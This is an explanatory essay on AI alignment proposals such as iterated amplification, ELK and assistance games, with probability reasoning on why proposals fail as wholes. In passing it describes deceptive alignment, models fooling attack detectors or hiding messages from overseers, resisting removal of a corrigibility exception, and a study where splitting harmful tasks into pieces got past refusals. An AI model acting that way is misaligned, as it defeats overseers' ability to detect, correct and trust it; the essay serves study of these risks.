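# Why full-solution alignment proposals stand or fall as wholes, and which of their parts outlast them

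## What is a full-solution alignment proposal?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. The problem comes from how developers build these systems. They choose an objective, which is a rule for scoring what the model does, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to raise the score. Nobody writes a modern model's behaviour line by line, so its developers know that it scored well in training but know much less about what it will do elsewhere.

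Definitions of alignment vary in breadth. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* gives a narrow and influential one, in which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help but may still get things wrong, so an honest mistake does not count as an alignment failure. A system is misaligned under this definition if it skilfully pursues something its operator never wanted.

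A full-solution alignment proposal is intended to cover everything from training to an AI system that is both aligned and competitive, even if its authors admit it has gaps. It relies on several components, which are the conditions, methods or results it needs to work. Plenty of alignment research doesn't attempt this. For example, a researcher can look for signs of deception inside a model without claiming to know how to build a safe one.

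### Outer alignment, inner alignment and competitiveness

A training objective can fail to capture what a person wants, and the model may end up pursuing something other than that objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) named the problem of preventing the first mismatch outer alignment and the problem of preventing the second inner alignment.

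Outer alignment means that the training objective rewards what people want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) repeats a textbook example in which it fails. A designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. The robot is doing exactly what the designer chose to reward, so this is not a malfunction.

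Inner alignment means that the trained model pursues the training objective, including in situations unlike training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes is red. Rewarding the agent for reaching anything red would have produced the same scores in those mazes, so the training data don't determine which of the two goals the agent learns. If it learned to reach red things, then in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it will navigate as competently as before, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

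The maze is a thought experiment, but researchers have seen the same problem in a trained agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. The agent learned to head for the end of the level, which had always coincided with getting the coin during training but no longer did afterwards. It learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. A system can also have both an incorrect reward and a wrong learned goal.

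In the 2019 paper's strict sense, inner alignment concerns models that themselves search for outputs that score well on some internal objective. Many later writers use the term more loosely, for any mismatch between the training objective and the learned goal. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model understands the training objective well enough to score highly on it as a means to some other end. Good behaviour in training is weak evidence against deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model would behave well there too. Newer documents often use other terms for roughly the same two problems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "specification gaming" for cases where the designers' objective is flawed in a way they did not foresee, and "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where the model pursues an undesired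 goal in situations unlike training.

An aligned system is competitive if it needs few more resources than an unaligned alternative and performs nearly as well. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) compared their training method on toy problems with ordinary training on the correct answers. Their method needed modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. A careful developer could probably accept a twofold increase, but a thousandfold increase would give developers who skipped the precaution a decisive advantage.

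### Hubinger's comparison of eleven proposals

By 2020 there were enough proposals to compare, but writers had mostly examined them one at a time and focused on outer alignment. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares eleven proposals on the same four questions and states explicitly how each would handle inner as well as outer alignment. Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety.

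Several of the eleven proposals are variants of iterated amplification, which the next part of this section introduces. Another is debate, in which two copies of a model argue before a human judge. Others train a model on a reward that a second model has learned from human feedback, or train agents in simulated environments that favour cooperation and honesty. STEM AI confines the system to science, engineering and mathematics so that it never needs to model people.

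Hubinger added the division of competitiveness into two criteria, because a method can be cheap to train but produce something of little use, or the reverse. The table sets out his four criteria and applies them to one of the simpler proposals, microscope AI. In this proposal, developers train a model purely to predict data. They use transparency tools, methods for reading what a network computes internally, first to check that the model is only predicting and then to extract what it has learned. People then act on that knowledge themselves.

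| Criterion | Hubinger's question | What it comes to for microscope AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | If a model really pursued the training objective, would people like that model? | Would a perfect predictor contain harmful optimisation? |
| Inner alignment | How can training guarantee that the model pursues that objective? | Can the tools detect optimisation before the model is able to hide it? |
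| Training competitiveness | Could a team with a reasonable lead afford the training without throwing the lead away? | Training predictors looks affordable, but what does extracting their knowledge cost? |
| Performance competitiveness | Would the finished system do the jobs for which people want advanced AI? | Is better human understanding enough, with no AI agents acting in the world? |

To show why a proposal must meet all four criteria, Hubinger gives the example of doing nothing, which carries no direct risk but leaves the world on the same course. A useful proposal has to change that course. It might show others how to build safe systems, produce a system capable enough to help with alignment research, or give its builders a lead large enough to reduce the danger in some other way.

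If microscope AI met every criterion except performance competitiveness, its builders would have a harmless and affordable source of knowledge. But anyone who wanted fine motor control, or thousands of decisions each too small to justify hiring a person, would still buy an agent from somebody else, whatever its goals. If only training competitiveness fails, the design is sound but too expensive for any team in a race to use. If only one of the alignment criteria fails, the system is capable and affordable but pursues the wrong goal. A proposal must meet all four criteria to deliver a safe and usable system, so the chance that the whole proposal works can be far lower than the chance that any one part does.

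A proposal can sometimes fail one criterion and still work, though, if another part of the design makes up for the failure. Hubinger defines outer alignment by what a model would do if it fitted the training objective perfectly, and he thinks microscope AI and STEM AI both probably fail by that standard. He doesn't reject either proposal for this reason, and writes that STEM AI "might still be aligned overall" if the inner alignment techniques stop harmful optimisation from arising in practice.

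Hubinger gives few verdicts. He mostly explains what meeting a criterion would depend on, such as how good transparency tools become or whether honest arguments beat dishonest ones. He also warns that the eleven proposals are his own versions, which the people behind the original ideas might not endorse, and that he covers only attempts to build advanced AI with machine learning, which excludes agreements not to build it at all.

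### Three well-known proposals

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei introduced iterated amplification at OpenAI in 2018. A person splits a hard question into easier ones (decomposition) and gives those to several copies of a weaker model. Together they answer better than the model could alone (amplification). Developers then train one fast model to reproduce the answers (distillation) and repeat the cycle with the improved model. The method was meant to provide a training signal for tasks that no person can perform or judge directly, such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network.

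Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the assistance game in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the game, a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so both do better if the person teaches the robot and the robot learns. The researchers offered it as a formal definition of the alignment problem and as a way to get machines to work towards what people value without anyone having to write those values down correctly in advance.

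*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) introduced the problem usually shortened to ELK, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond. The AI finds a plan after which the camera still shows the diamond, but people can't tell whether the diamond is safe or someone has tampered with the camera. The AI's internal model of events may contain the answer. A solution to ELK would be a training method that gets the AI to report that answer truthfully, even where people cannot check.

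Strictly, ELK is one problem inside a larger plan. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of its ELK report, describes ELK as an open problem that fits into "our plan for solving alignment in the worst case". The report's three authors hoped to combine a solution to ELK with amplification and other ideas to solve outer alignment completely, and thought the same techniques would probably help with inner alignment. The 2018 paper on amplification likewise deals with the training signal, and Hubinger added checks for deception to it. In both cases, the full-solution proposal is the named idea together with the plan around it.

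None of these authors presented a finished plan. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the idea as "in its very early stages". The experiments covered five toy problems and used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei state that such tests do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how to compute the best pair of strategies for a human and a robot that can coordinate perfectly beforehand. They add that this does not solve the game, because a real robot and person would not have agreed on their strategies. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call their report "very preliminary" and their ideas for extending ELK to a full solution to outer alignment "still rough". Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%.

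Pointing out that the proposals had gaps only repeats what their authors wrote. It is harder to say whether a single design could close all the gaps in one proposal at once.

### Work that does not depend on one plan

A full-solution proposal is one of several ways to organise alignment research. Neel Nanda's *My overview of the AI alignment landscape* (2021) sorts the field by motive. One of its categories is "agendas to build safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, his catch-all term for the powerful AI that people worry about). Researchers with such an agenda work out a specific plan for building AGI safely, then test the plan and look for its limits. The table of contents of his longer draft, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, lists three of these agendas: iterated amplification, debate, and making AI "human-compatible", the programme that includes assistance games.

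Nanda contrasts these with "robustly good approaches", such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness and forecasting. Many rough arguments support each approach, and researchers who disagree about how AI will develop can still agree to do the work. An agenda rests on a careful chain of reasoning, so one bad step is a serious problem. A flaw in one argument matters much less for a robustly good approach, but the overall case for it is looser and harder to analyse. Nanda adds that an approach with this label is not guaranteed to be beneficial.

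Nanda also wrote that each agenda is "far from a complete and concrete plan". He thinks of agendas as confusions to explore and assumptions to test, with a concrete plan as the eventual goal. He expected other researchers to find his categories "reasonable but controversial", and the longer draft is now labeled "extremely out of date". But the difference in how exposed the categories are to a single bad link does not depend on which projects were active in 2021.

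Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a different distinction. She separates alignment components, the elements an aligned system must have, from alignment enablers, which make those elements easier to get right. Her components are outer and inner alignment, so she uses the word more narrowly than someone who calls every condition or method in a proposal a component. Her enablers include interpretability, theoretical work on what agency is, and the study of bad incentives that AI systems are likely to have by default.

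Krakovna groups iterated amplification, debate and ELK under outer alignment. So an idea that Nanda classifies as an agenda for safe AGI is, in Krakovna's scheme, a candidate for one element of an aligned system, to be combined with whatever turns out to work for inner alignment. The technical content is the same in both schemes, but they differ in how much the idea is meant to achieve by itself.

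*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups research by stage of work rather than by whole plan. It starts with risk assessment, then moves to developing trustworthy systems, which it divides into defining a system's purpose, building the system, and verifying that it works as specified. A method can be useful at one of these stages even if the plan it came from never succeeds.

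## What follows when a proposal needs every part to work at once?

A proposal is conjunctive if it succeeds only when all its components succeed. Hubinger's four criteria are nearly conjunctive, because a proposal that fails one usually fails altogether. The chance that a conjunctive proposal works depends on how likely each component is to succeed and on whether the components tend to succeed and fail together.

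### The chain rule and its bounds

Let C1, C2, … Cn stand for the success of each component. The chain rule of probability gives the chance that they all succeed:

P(all) = P(C1) × P(C2 | C1) × P(C3 | C1 and C2) × …

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the probability that component 2 works given that component 1 does. Each later factor is likewise conditional on all the earlier components working. If the components are independent, meaning that the success of one is no evidence about the others, each factor is that component's own probability.

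People rarely know the conditional probabilities, but two bounds hold whatever they are:

- P(all) is at most the smallest P(Ci), since the whole can't succeed more often than its least likely component.
- P(all) is at least the sum of the P(Ci) minus (n − 1), or zero if that number is negative.

The whole fails only if some component fails, so its chance of failure is at most the sum of the components' chances of failure. This gives the lower bound on its chance of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the same result for valid arguments, where the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. If three premises each have an uncertainty of 1/11, the conclusion can have an uncertainty of up to 3/11, and a fourth like them raises the limit to 4/11. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs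 all of them, some assignment of probabilities reaches the limit.

If a proposal needs five components and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance that the whole proposal works depends on how their failures overlap. If the components are independent, the chance is about 33% (0.8^5). If they all fail in the same 20% of cases, it is 80%. If each fails in a different 20% of cases, one of them always fails and the chance is zero. So someone can be 80% confident in each part of a plan and still have no reason to expect the plan to work.

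| Five components | Whole, if independent | Whole, whatever the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| All at 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| All at 0.8 | 0.33 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Four at 0.8, one at 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 to 0.1 |

The last row shows what happens if new evidence cuts confidence in one component from 0.8 to 0.1. Because the proposal needs every component, confidence in the whole can then be at most 0.1, however good the other four are. A plan with a low chance of success may still deserve funding, since that also depends on what success would be worth. Confidence in the other four components needs to change only if they share an assumption with the one in doubt.

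### What a shared assumption does

Suppose that all five components rely on trained models behaving in new situations much as they did in training, and that this assumption has a 0.8 chance of being true. Each component has a 0.9 chance of working if the assumption is true and a 0.4 chance if it is false, and the components are otherwise independent. Each component still has a 0.8 chance overall, but the chance that all five work is 0.47, compared with 0.33 if they were fully independent. Each success makes the shared assumption more likely to be true, so the factors in the chain rule, which are the chances that each component works given that the earlier ones did, rise from 0.80 to 0.85, 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90.

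If one component fails, the probability of the shared assumption drops from 0.8 to 0.4, and the chance that each remaining component works drops from 0.8 to 0.6. A plan built on one shared assumption is more likely to work as a whole than a plan with five unrelated risks, but the failure of one part makes the others less credible.

Shared weaknesses have the opposite effect on backup safeguards, raising the overall chance of failure. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques, any one of which would be enough to prevent disaster, and give each a 0.1 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is still 0.1, so the nine extra techniques add no protection.

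### Alternatives within one component

A component is often a job that several methods might do. If three independent methods each have a 0.4 chance of doing it, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78. Suppose the plan has four other components that each have a 0.8 chance of working, and all the components are independent. Adding the two extra methods then raises the plan's chance of working from 0.16 to 0.32. If the three methods would all fail for the same reason, the component's chance of working stays at 0.4.

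The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Ernest Adams's way of including such alternatives in the bound. Each premise gets a weight between 0 and 1 for how essential it is. If a conclusion needs p and either q or r, p has weight 1 and q and r have weight ½ each. An irrelevant premise has weight 0. In the encyclopedia's example, giving every premise a weight of 1, including an irrelevant one, puts an upper limit of 9/11 on the conclusion's uncertainty. Using Adams's weights lowers the limit to 3/11. Someone listing the components of an alignment proposal can make the same mistake by treating a helpful extra as a requirement, or one of several possible methods as the only one.

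Backups can also do harm. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a near meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The figure of 0.78 assumes that a team can try each method without spoiling the others or disturbing the rest of the design.

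### Joint consistency

The chain rule gives a sensible answer only if C1 to Cn all describe the same design. People often ask only whether each component could be achieved by some design. Joint consistency is a stronger requirement, because a single design must achieve them all.

Suppose a training method has one adjustable setting, the amount of computation used to check the model. The method is competitive if the checks at most double the computation needed for training, and it catches deception only if they increase it tenfold. A design with light checks is certain to meet the first condition, and a design with heavy checks is certain to meet the second. Multiplying those two probabilities gives 1, but no design can meet both conditions. The second factor should be the probability that a design catches deception given that it is competitive, which is zero.

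Checking components one or two at a time doesn't show that they will all work together. If a project has ten months and three safety checks take four months each, any two checks fit into the schedule but all three don't.

Dung and Mai compare seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail, such as a high cost, sudden jumps in capability, or deception early in training. By their count, each condition is harmless to at least one method, but no method is safe from all seven. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, is cheap but exposed to five of them. "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, avoids four of those five, though it would probably perform so much worse that companies wouldn't adopt it. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and several entries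 in it are debatable. They think that debate combined with direct adjustment of a model's internal representations would cover almost all of the conditions "if these techniques are compatible", which nobody has shown.

When a proposal leaves many details unsettled, it is hard to test whether its parts are consistent with one another. Its author can answer an objection about cost by describing a cheap version and an objection about safety by describing a careful one, and each answer may be correct even if no single version is both cheap and safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this kind of objection to iterated amplification. Answering it requires choosing one version and defending it against every objection.

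A conflict between requirements may not be permanent. In the example with the adjustable setting, a single design could meet both conditions if a new method cut the resources needed for the checks to a tenth. An impossibility proof would have to rule out every such improvement, which is much harder than showing that today's versions are incompatible.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

A design may be unsafe even if every component works. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, writes that "Safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). Dulac and colleagues point out that accidents can happen when every component is operating but the components interact unsafely. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) recounts that software engineers have long studied the same problem under the name "feature interaction".

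Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives about the smallest possible example for AI agents. Two agents each hold a different permitted capability, and together they can obtain a forbidden third capability that neither could obtain alone. For instance, one agent might be able to read private medical records and the other to publish web pages. Spera, who works at a company with a provisional patent on the method, says the mathematics is not new. He also examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% included a step with more than one prerequisite. This shows that the structure is common, but not that it often leads to harm.

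Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove the stronger result that no way of approving agents one at a time can settle which pairs are safe. Their proof uses two senders and two receivers. Sender 1 transmits the number 1 and stops, and sender 2 transmits the number 2 and stops. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it receives a 1, receiver 2 runs it if it receives a 2, and otherwise they do nothing. Each of the four is harmless alone. Suppose an inspector wants a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on it. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are a safe pair, so both must be on the list. Sender 2 and receiver 1 are also a safe pair, so they must be on it too. But then the list approves sender 1 with receiver 1, which is a dangerous pair.

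Franco and Gershenson report tests by Kothamasu and colleagues in which language models refused between 88% and 96% of harmful tasks when shown the whole task. When the experimenters split the tasks into harmless-looking pieces and sent them to separate sessions, the refusal rate fell to between 6% and 17%. This shows that a model can't refuse a task because of its harmful purpose if the piece it receives doesn't reveal that purpose, which matters for any proposal that divides work among many copies of a model. The result doesn't show that ordinary decomposition is dangerous, because the experimenters chose the pieces to get past the refusals.

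It is still possible to argue from parts to wholes. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers state what each part guarantees and what it needs from its neighbours, then check that the guarantees meet those needs. Designers can also limit how the parts affect each other. Dulac and colleagues credit the safety of air traffic control to such limits. Planners divide the airspace into sectors that barely interact and keep enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake in time.

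An alignment proposal that combines aligned parts also needs a reason to expect the combination to be aligned. That reason is another component, with its own probability of being right. If a proposal has five other components, and all six have an independent 0.8 chance of working, the chance that the whole proposal works is 0.26 instead of the 0.33 for five.

### Worst-case guarantees

Some researchers set a standard under which even more things must go right at once. In *My research methodology*, Christiano calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment work only if neural networks learn, generalise and change with scale in certain ways. Christiano wants methods that would work however networks turn out to behave. He looks for a competitive algorithm for which nobody can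 tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment, and he calls this "a much higher bar".

To meet this standard, a method needs not only every component to work, but also to work in every plausible scenario. A method that works in 99 of a hundred equally likely scenarios succeeds 99% of the time, but it fails when judged by the worst case, as does a method that works in only fifty. Progress from fifty scenarios to 99 might matter a great deal to anyone who had to use the method, but the method would still fail the standard.

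The worst-case standard lets researchers reject an idea with one convincing story of how it would fail, which they can look for with pen and paper before anyone trains a large model. The story also shows what the next version has to fix. For someone searching for a complete solution, this can be more useful than a success rate measured on today's models, which may not hold for later ones.

An average-case goal allows more partial results. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, now pursues one such goal in its work on mechanistic estimators, which predict a network's behaviour from its weights rather than from samples of its outputs. ARC conjectures that every network architecture has an estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks with that architecture. The conjecture could still be true if the estimator did badly on a few networks. ARC already has an algorithm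 that beats random sampling for one simple kind of network, and that result holds even if the general conjecture is false.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The main objection to multiplying probabilities in this way is that it can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky's example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

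Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such forecasts. People fail to condition each stage on success at the earlier ones, and even those who try don't revise their picture of the world far enough. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages lowers the final estimate, which gives a motivated sceptic a reason to add more. He advises against the method altogether. Arbital's later *Multiple stage fallacy* is more cautious and describes the fallacy as "purported".

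The programmer Jeff Kaufman disagreed with Yudkowsky, who had ridiculed his estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing bodies for later revival, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had conditioned every step on the earlier ones and that he knew of only one realistic route to revival. He accepted that it is hard to fully imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened, but he thought that listing the steps protects people from the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how much a project involves. He added that businesses use the same method to predict how many visitors will become customers, and that it works better than guessing the total.

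The chain rule is a theorem, so the dispute is about the numbers people put into it. For alignment proposals, poor conditioning can produce errors in either direction. If the components share an assumption, early successes should raise confidence in the later ones, and simple multiplication gives too low an answer, as with 0.33 against 0.47 in the example above. If the components compete for the same resources, success at one makes another less likely, and simple multiplication gives too high an answer. For example, a design known to be cheap is less likely to have thorough checks. Yudkowsky's correction raises the estimate, but the estimate can fall to zero if the components cannot all work together.

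A proposal can fail to work as described and still leave developers who follow it with an aligned system, because one part of a design may make up for the failure of another, as Hubinger thought might happen with STEM AI. Also, several proposals can each have a small chance of working while the chance that at least one works is much larger. If ten independent proposals each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one success is about 40%.

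Splitting a component into smaller steps shouldn't change its probability, so a critic who adds stages can check that the steps' probabilities still multiply to the original figure. If a component at 0.8 becomes two equally likely steps, each conditional probability has to be about 0.89. A critic who gives both steps 0.8 lowers the component's probability to 0.64 without any new evidence. Doing this to all five components lowers the probability of the whole proposal from 0.33 to 0.11.

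If a proposal really needs a component, and good evidence puts that component's chance of working at 0.1, the proposal's chance of working is at most 0.1. Yudkowsky's objection has much less force against this upper bound, which involves no multiplication and doesn't depend on the number of stages. The proposal's defenders can dispute the evidence or show that the proposal would work without the component.

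## What had to hold together for iterated amplification?

The requirements behind Yudkowsky's objection to iterated amplification are easiest to see by following the procedure and asking what each step relies on.

Christiano designed iterated amplification to exceed human ability using only training methods that stay close to human behaviour. He wanted to escape a trade-off between safety and capability. A model that learns by imitating a person is fairly safe because it stays within the range of what people do, but it won't become much more capable than that person. A model that learns by pursuing a broad goal, such as making a client happy with the eventual results, can become far more capable, but it runs into the outer alignment problem, because a powerful optimiser could do terrible things with a goal that is almost right.

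### The procedure

Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) sets out the steps, using a personal assistant as the example:

1. A person, H, does the job, and developers train a model, A0, to imitate H.
2. H does the job again with the help of many copies of A0. One copy finds a time for a meeting, another orders lunch and another balances the client's budget. With their help, H makes better decisions than H could alone. Cotra calls this combined system Amplify(H, A0).
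3. Developers train a new model, A1, to produce quickly what Amplify(H, A0) produces slowly. This is the distillation step.
4. H then works with copies of A1, developers distil that system into A2, and the cycle repeats.

Every round follows the same rule, A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n))). The human, H, stays the same and only the helpers, A(n), improve. Cotra assumes that A(0) is nearly as capable as H, but readers pointed out that Christiano did not require this. If A(0) is useless, H can ignore it and do the first round alone.

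One reader worked out how the system grows if H always has two helpers and the first two are useless. A1 imitates one person, A2 imitates a group of three, and A(n) imitates a group of 2^n − 1. After twenty rounds, the model imitates a group of more than a million people, and distillation makes it unnecessary to employ them.

Cotra compares the procedure to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play the board game Go. Its neural network suggests moves, a slow search explores where they lead, and training then teaches the network to predict what the search will choose. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who won, which keeps AlphaGo Zero's training on target. Iterated amplification has no such outside score, so it can only take H's thinking as far as that thinking would eventually go. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than a person thinking for an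 unlimited time, but he didn't consider this a strong objection because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

### The inductive argument

The case for trusting the final model works like a proof by induction. H is trustworthy, and A0 imitates H. Suppose that some later model, A(n), is aligned. A team of H and many copies of A(n) should also be aligned, and more capable than the model it is about to train. An aligned overseer that is more capable than its student can catch the student's mistakes, so A(n+1) should be aligned too. If this holds in every round, the last model is aligned even if H could never have judged its work alone.

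The argument holds only if amplification preserves alignment, distillation preserves it when the overseer is capable enough, and amplification produces an overseer that is capable enough. Christiano liked this structure because it splits one hard problem into two that look easier. He still expected amplification or distillation to contain almost all of the difficulty.

Even if the argument works, the result would be weaker than the phrase "aligned AI" might suggest. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders explains that Christiano was aiming for an agent about as capable as some known unaligned learning algorithm. The agent might still cause a catastrophe by mistake, which Christiano's definition of alignment allows.

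### Decomposition and distillation

Amplification adds ability only if H can split hard thinking into pieces that weaker helpers can handle. Cotra states this as two assumptions: that there is some threshold of general ability above which a person with enough helpers, memory and time could solve any problem an arbitrarily intelligent system could, and that at least some people are above it. If either is false, the models stop improving at some point. Developers who wanted more capability would then need another method, which the inductive argument doesn't cover.

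Creative insight is a possible counterexample. Someone who has worked on a problem for months may suddenly think of a solution with no idea how their brain found it, and it is hard to see how they could divide that work among helpers.

Decomposition also has to be safe. Suppose H wants to know what a user would like done. Saunders considers splitting this question into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" This sensible-looking split produces an action optimised for an approximate model of the user's values, which is the problem the procedure was supposed to avoid.

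Distillation has to reproduce the amplified system's behaviour without giving the new model different goals. If it fails in one round, the copies that help H in the next round have the wrong goals, and they help train their own successor. The risk depends partly on whether the new model is trained to imitate the amplified system's answers or rewarded for producing answers that the amplified system approves of. Christiano preferred training for approval. This gives the model a reason to find answers that look good to the amplified system, so that system has to be hard to fool.

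### Informed oversight

Informed oversight means the overseer can work out everything the model knows about how good a proposed action is. Being more intelligent than the model isn't enough, because the model may have had thoughts the overseer did not.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives two examples. In one, a model solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and gives the overseer part of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds don't match the model's part, so it can't tell whether that part leads to a full solution. In the other, the overseer wants cat pictures with no hidden messages but can't detect them. It must give every picture the same score, so it can't reward the model for leaving the messages out.

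A reader's comment on the page points out that the Sudoku model can prove its answer is good by showing the rest of the solution, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean. There is only a proof that it isn't, which a deceptive model won't provide.

Christiano illustrated the danger with a model that protects a computer network. If the overseer gives a high reward whenever the network appears not to have been attacked, the model may learn to fool the attack detector. The overseer could instead refuse to reward any action whose benefits it can't foresee. But then the model has no reason to use knowledge that the overseer lacks, and it will perform worse than a rival rewarded for results. Without informed oversight, the proposal therefore fails on either safety or competitiveness, depending on which approach the developer chooses.

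One possible remedy is to show the overseer the model's internal reasoning as well as its output. This requires some way to interpret that reasoning. Christiano hoped that amplification would help, since the overseer would be more capable than the model and could share some of its computation.

### Reliability

In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing alignment into two main problems: giving a good training signal and avoiding catastrophic failures. Informed oversight belongs to the first problem and reliability to the second. A reliable model never fails catastrophically, even on inputs unlike any in its training. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts Christiano's way of combining the two requirements, under which developers can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably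 and earns a high reward on average.

A good average score is weak evidence against rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, it will probably pass a million tests, and a capable model might need only one opportunity to do irreversible damage. Christiano narrowed the condition to ruling out malign failures, in which the model uses its intelligence against the people it works for, and set aside failures of competence.

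He described three approaches. In adversarial training, a person or another model looks for inputs that make the model fail, and developers then train the model on those inputs. In verification, developers try to prove that no such input exists. They could also use transparency tools to look for signs that the model would misbehave under other conditions.

All three have obvious difficulties. For adversarial training, Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The twentieth would take 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years, so failures would occur in the world that the developers could never have found. Verification needs a precise statement of what counts as a catastrophe. Transparency can show that a model is dangerous, but repeatedly training away the problems it reveals may leave only those that people can't recognise.

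*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested the first approach. The researchers built a classifier to filter out story continuations in which someone gets injured, with injuries standing in for catastrophes. People then searched for injuries the classifier missed, some using a software tool, and the researchers trained it on those examples. The test is useful, but recognising an injury in a story is much easier than recognising a catastrophic plan from a system more capable than its overseer.

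Christiano thought all three approaches to reliability were more likely to work if the overseer was much more capable than the model, and amplification was meant to provide such an overseer. The overseer would also need informed oversight to recognise a malign failure. A failure of amplification or informed oversight would therefore make reliability less likely too.

### Willingness to be corrected

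No round of training will be perfect, so Christiano needed a property that could survive small errors. He chose corrigibility, broadly defined. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he describes a corrigible AI as one that helps people find and fix mistakes in how they built it, keeps them informed, and leaves them in control of their resources.

He gives two reasons to expect this to work. The first is that corrigibility should be easy to learn, because a model needs only a rough understanding of people to predict that they want it to switch off when they press the off button, or don't want it to lie to them. Developers should also be able to see, long before models become dangerous, whether the models are learning corrigibility.

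Corrigibility should also tend to repair itself. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of its overseer's preferences can still know that the overseer would want the error corrected, so it will help correct it and build successors that do the same. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because small missteps lead back to the path. Amplification may shift the system's values a little, but the system will keep trying to correct the shift as long as it stays corrigible.

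If corrigibility turned out to be hard to learn, or if amplification destroyed it, small errors could accumulate from round to round with nothing to correct them. Another danger is that a model might be corrigible with one exception, such as refusing to delete its records. Such a model would look nearly perfect in tests, yet it might resist any attempt to remove the exception.

Christiano accepted that corrigibility can't replace reliability, because a learned willingness to be corrected might fail on an unusual input. When a reader asked how alignment could survive in extreme situations that nobody can test, he answered that corrigibility had to make sense and be easy enough to learn, and that some technique had to prevent catastrophic failures outside the training conditions. He thought corrigibility probably met both of its conditions, though this was "far from certain", and was less confident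 about the technique. Corrigibility remains in dispute, and critics were still publishing essays such as *Against Corrigibility* in 2026.

### Cost

Once trained, a distilled model should cost about as much to run as any other model of its size. Training costs more because the developers have to run the amplified overseer. Christiano proposed limiting this extra cost by consulting the overseer on only some of the model's actions.

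Suppose the overseer costs k times as much to run as the model and judges a fraction f of the model's actions. The total cost is about 1 + kf times the cost of running the model alone. If the overseer costs ten times as much as the model and judges one action in ten, the total is double the cost of the model alone. If it costs a thousand times as much, judging one action in ten makes the total about 101 times higher, and to keep the total at double, it can judge only one action in a thousand.

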